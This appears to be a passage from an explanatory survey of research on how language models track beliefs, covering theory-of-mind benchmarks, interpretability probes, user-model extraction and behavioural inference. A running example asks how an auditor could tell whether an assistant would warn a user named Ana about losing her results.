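A model may also fail a belief test because it has failed to track the events in the story. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that separates this problem from errors in reasoning about beliefs. A language model translates the story into a formal planning language, an ordinary program works out the state of the world after each action, and the language model then answers the question. Scores on several benchmarks rose substantially. An auditor of Ana's assistant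 would want to know whether it misjudged her beliefs or failed to track the notice's arrival, because the two faults need different repairs.

Correct answers on false-belief tasks also need careful interpretation. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of 41 open-weight models, reports that earlier researchers often found language models somewhat sensitive to a character's beliefs, but that small changes to the story could remove this sensitivity. Researchers still dispute whether the task measures the same ability in a language model as in a person.

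### How a model finds a character's belief

Looking inside a model can show whether it tracks beliefs systematically. For *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container, sometimes without seeing what the other does. They studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using 80 examples that the model under study had answered correctly.

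Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers in three steps:

1. As it reads the story, it marks each character, container and drink as first or second. Alongside each drink, it stores the marks of the character and container that go with it.
2. When it reaches the question, it uses the marks for Carla and the cup to find the mark of the matching drink, which is "second".
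3. It uses that mark to look back at the story and retrieve the word "coffee".

If the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model forms another marker that lets it add information about her actions to its representation of Bob's beliefs.

The researchers tested this account by copying activations from a second story into the original one. In the second story, Carla goes first and fills her cup with tea. Copying activations from late in the calculation changed the answer in the original story from "coffee" to "tea", as one would expect if the model had already retrieved the word. Copying them from an earlier stage changed the answer to "beer". Beer is not the correct answer to either question, but it is the first drink in the original story, and "first" was the mark that the model had found in the second story. A probe that only found a correlation with the right answer could not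 have predicted this result.

This is good evidence that the models use these representations, but it covers only invented stories with a fixed structure. The researchers did find signs of the same mechanism in another set of stories. They analysed only correct answers, so the results don't show what happens when the models fail.

The model stores the parts of the answer while it reads and combines them when it reaches the question, so until then there may be no single state that represents "Carla believes the cup contains coffee". An auditor who searched the assistant's activations for "Ana believes r" between conversations might find nothing, even if the assistant would give a definite answer when asked. A specification would therefore have to include the question the assistant is asked when the auditor reads its activations.

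*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) proposes instead that a model stores the real value and the value someone believes in the same place, and separates them by how it routes information. In this account, beliefs about beliefs use that place too. If this is right, a probe that reads only the stored value might return "scratch folder" without showing whether that is where the results are or where Ana thinks they are.

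### Compressing what a model believes about its user

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, worked with ordinary conversations instead of stories. Their method condenses what a model has concluded about its user into a short list of numbers:

1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, such as the user's level of education. The researchers vary the wording and the order of the options, and average the probabilities it gives to each answer.
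2. A trained matrix compresses the model's activations at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers.
3. A second matrix adds these numbers to the activations of a copy of the model, which sees the question but not the conversation.
4. Training adjusts the two matrices until the copy gives the same probabilities as the original.

The copy has never seen the conversation, so anything it gets right about this particular user has to come from the 128 numbers. Holmov and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using 13 attributes and about 58,000 conversations, 7,000 of them held out for testing. Probes could read the attributes from the 128 numbers almost as well as from the full activations, which are 32 times larger, with a difference in F1 of at most 4 per cent. Changing the numbers also changed the model's answers about the user and some of its other replies, so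 the model uses this information. These changes sometimes affected answers about other attributes as well.

Another result concerns uniformity. Earlier researchers often trained probes on messages that announced an attribute directly, and Holmov and colleagues reproduced such a probe for each model. These probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 (1 is perfect) on similar announcements but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, where probes that read the 128 numbers scored 0.66 to 0.68. An auditor who tested a probe only on sentences such as "I believe that q" could therefore badly overestimate how well it would read Ana's beliefs from her ordinary messages.

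The method reads how the model represents 13 attributes of the user, such as her level of education or how much she trusts AI. It does not read nested beliefs, such as how the model represents what Ana believes about a scratch folder. A developer could add questions like "Does the user believe that the restart will erase her results?", but the list would still be fixed, and Ana may have a belief about almost anything.

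The training target is also the model's own answers, not the facts about the user. This is the right target for a map, since an auditor needs to know what the model represents even when the model is wrong. But the auditor still has to compare the map with what Ana actually believes. If the model confuses "Does Ana believe r?" with "Is r true?", the 128 numbers will reproduce the confusion. Zou warns in the Stanford interview that a model that builds a picture of its user may also rely on stereotypes. A good probe could reveal a stereotype, but the auditor would still need evidence about the user to recognise it as one.

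### Inferring a hidden user model from outside

Someone without access to the activations can still learn about a user model from the choices it influences. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) study this as a threat to privacy in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*. They define a user model as whatever user-specific information a system uses to make a decision, which may be a readable profile, a set of numbers or a selection of old records.

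One choice is rarely enough to identify that information. If an assistant recommends vegetarian restaurants to someone who did not mention a diet, it may have recorded that the user is vegetarian, but it may also recommend such restaurants to everyone, or something else in the request may have led to the choice. Li and colleagues therefore compare choices across ordinary tasks and keep only the explanations that still fit. If the same user asked for help catering a meeting, a vegetarian menu would support the first explanation and a meat-heavy one would count against it.

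In tests on four benchmarks with three kinds of user model, the approach recovered more than six times as much as the best of seven earlier methods, by the paper's measure. It also worked on three commercial memory services. A permission that lets the assistant hold an opinion of Ana's but not pass on the record may therefore protect her less than it seems to, because the assistant's choices can reveal the opinion.

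For the same reason, an auditor can conclude little from a single missing warning. If Ana's assistant doesn't warn her about the restart, it may represent her as believing r, but it may also have concluded that she no longer needs the results, or have failed to connect the two messages itself. The auditor could check whether it reminds her to copy the files before some other deadline, or what it writes when she asks for a list of tonight's risks. These checks can narrow down the explanations, but they can't reveal a belief about Ana that doesn't affect anything the assistant does.

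### Information that the model does not use

A probe can succeed by making an inference that the model has not made. Suppose the assistant's activations record that Ana received both messages. A sufficiently powerful probe could learn to combine the two facts and output "r follows from what Ana has read", even if the assistant had never combined them. The auditor would then attribute the probe's conclusion to the assistant.

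Simple probes reduce this risk because they can compute less themselves. Researchers can also test a probe by editing the activations. If changing the supposed belief doesn't change any of the assistant's behaviour, the probe has probably found information that the assistant doesn't use. But any large enough change to a network's activations will have some effect. Holmov and colleagues therefore compared their edits with random changes of the same size, which also altered a noticeable share of the answers in one model. An edit can also put a network into a state that it would never reach by reading text, so even a clear effect shows only that the model can use the state in this way. The evidence is better when researchers predict a specific and unexpected answer, as with "beer" in the story about Bob and Carla.

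### Several maps for the same states

Even if the model uses a state, the auditor may have described it wrongly. A state that is active whenever the user believes p may represent "the user believes p", "someone has told the user p", "most people believe p" or "p appeared in the conversation". If these always occur together in the test set, even perfect accuracy on that set cannot show which one the state represents. Herrmann and Levinstein expect the problem to persist for probes trained only on accuracy or coherence, because there are very many such rival descriptions.

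The practical reply is to find cases where the rival maps differ. For example, Ana may have received a message she never opened, or she may believe something that nobody told her and few people think. Each case rules out some of the rivals, but never all of them. However, the auditor doesn't always need a unique answer. Lang and Forré showed that a belief model can recover a person's values without matching her own concepts exactly. Similarly, if two maps agree in every situation where the warning rule depends on what Ana believes, the auditor can check the rule with either. The risk is that the maps differ in a situation that nobody thought to test, and Ana's could easily be one.

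### Whether belief is the right word

Some researchers doubt that a language model has beliefs, because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to achieve with how it achieves it. Tracking what is true may be a good way to predict text, just as evolution selected for reproduction and produced animals that track some truths. They accept that models may have no state that meets their standards for belief, and think that talk of belief would then be of little use.

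A second doubt is that models are too inconsistent to have anything like beliefs, since different wordings of a question can produce incompatible answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026) made this measurable in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. If a model has something like a belief, a single number for the belief's strength should predict the model's answers to many different prompts about the same case.

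Smolin and Wilder used three settings: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment produced the higher result. In each setting, a model gave 16 responses for each of 500 cases. The responses were probabilities, decisions, and choices about whether to accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder estimated the number from one kind of response and used it to predict the others.

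For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The number also accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the responses. Less capable models did much worse. Adding a second number did not noticeably improve the predictions. It is therefore useful to speak of a degree of belief for capable models in these settings, even if some answers conflict.

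The study concerns models' own beliefs about yes-or-no facts. It shows that attributing beliefs to models predicts their behaviour, but not that they have matching internal states. An auditor could adapt it to users' beliefs by asking Ana's assistant several questions about the same situation, such as how likely she is to believe r, whether the news would surprise her, whether to warn her, and whether she will move the files tonight if nobody says anything. If one number predicted all the answers, the auditor could reasonably treat it as the assistant's degree of belief in B(Ana, r). If not, a specification that refers to the assistant's belief in B(Ana, r) would have nothing definite to apply to.

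Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief can change considerably while it reasons about a case. An assistant might first assume that Ana has connected the two messages and conclude a few sentences later that she hasn't. The specification should therefore apply to the assistant's view at the moment it decides whether to warn her.

### Do any of these tests cover Ana's mistake?

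None of these studies tests whether a model can represent a user who believes the premises but has missed the conclusion. In KaBLE's first-person task, the user states the belief. The closest task in KaBLE is an "awareness" task, in which Suzgun and colleagues accept "undeterminable" as an answer. That answer allows for a person who has not drawn a conclusion, but the task doesn't require the model to notice that they haven't. In Prakash and colleagues' stories and Ackerman's game, people are ignorant or mistaken because they did not see something happen. The same is true in DEL-ToM, whose simulator tracks unseen moves using a logic in which nobody misses a consequence of what they believe.

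Good results on these tests would therefore not show that an assistant will warn Ana. A model could pass all of them with the rule "people believe whatever follows from what they have seen and heard", which assumes that people are logically omniscient about the information they have received. Some models tend to answer whether a statement is true when asked whether the user believes it. They might similarly answer whether r follows when asked whether Ana has inferred it.

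A suitable test would be easy to construct. The model would be given a user's messages from several weeks, with q in one and "if q then r" in another, and then answer four questions: whether r is true, whether the user believes q, whether she believes "if q then r", and whether she believes r. In one version, a calendar entry to copy the results tomorrow would show that she had missed r. In a second, she would ask a colleague for space to move the results before tonight, which would show that she had noticed r. A third would contain no evidence either way, so the model's answer should be uncertain. An omniscient user model would attribute belief in r to her in all three versions. A model that only reported what users had written would answer that she doesn't believe r, even in the second. The researchers could then run the same conversations with the model able to send a warning, and compare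 its answers about her beliefs with whether it warns her.
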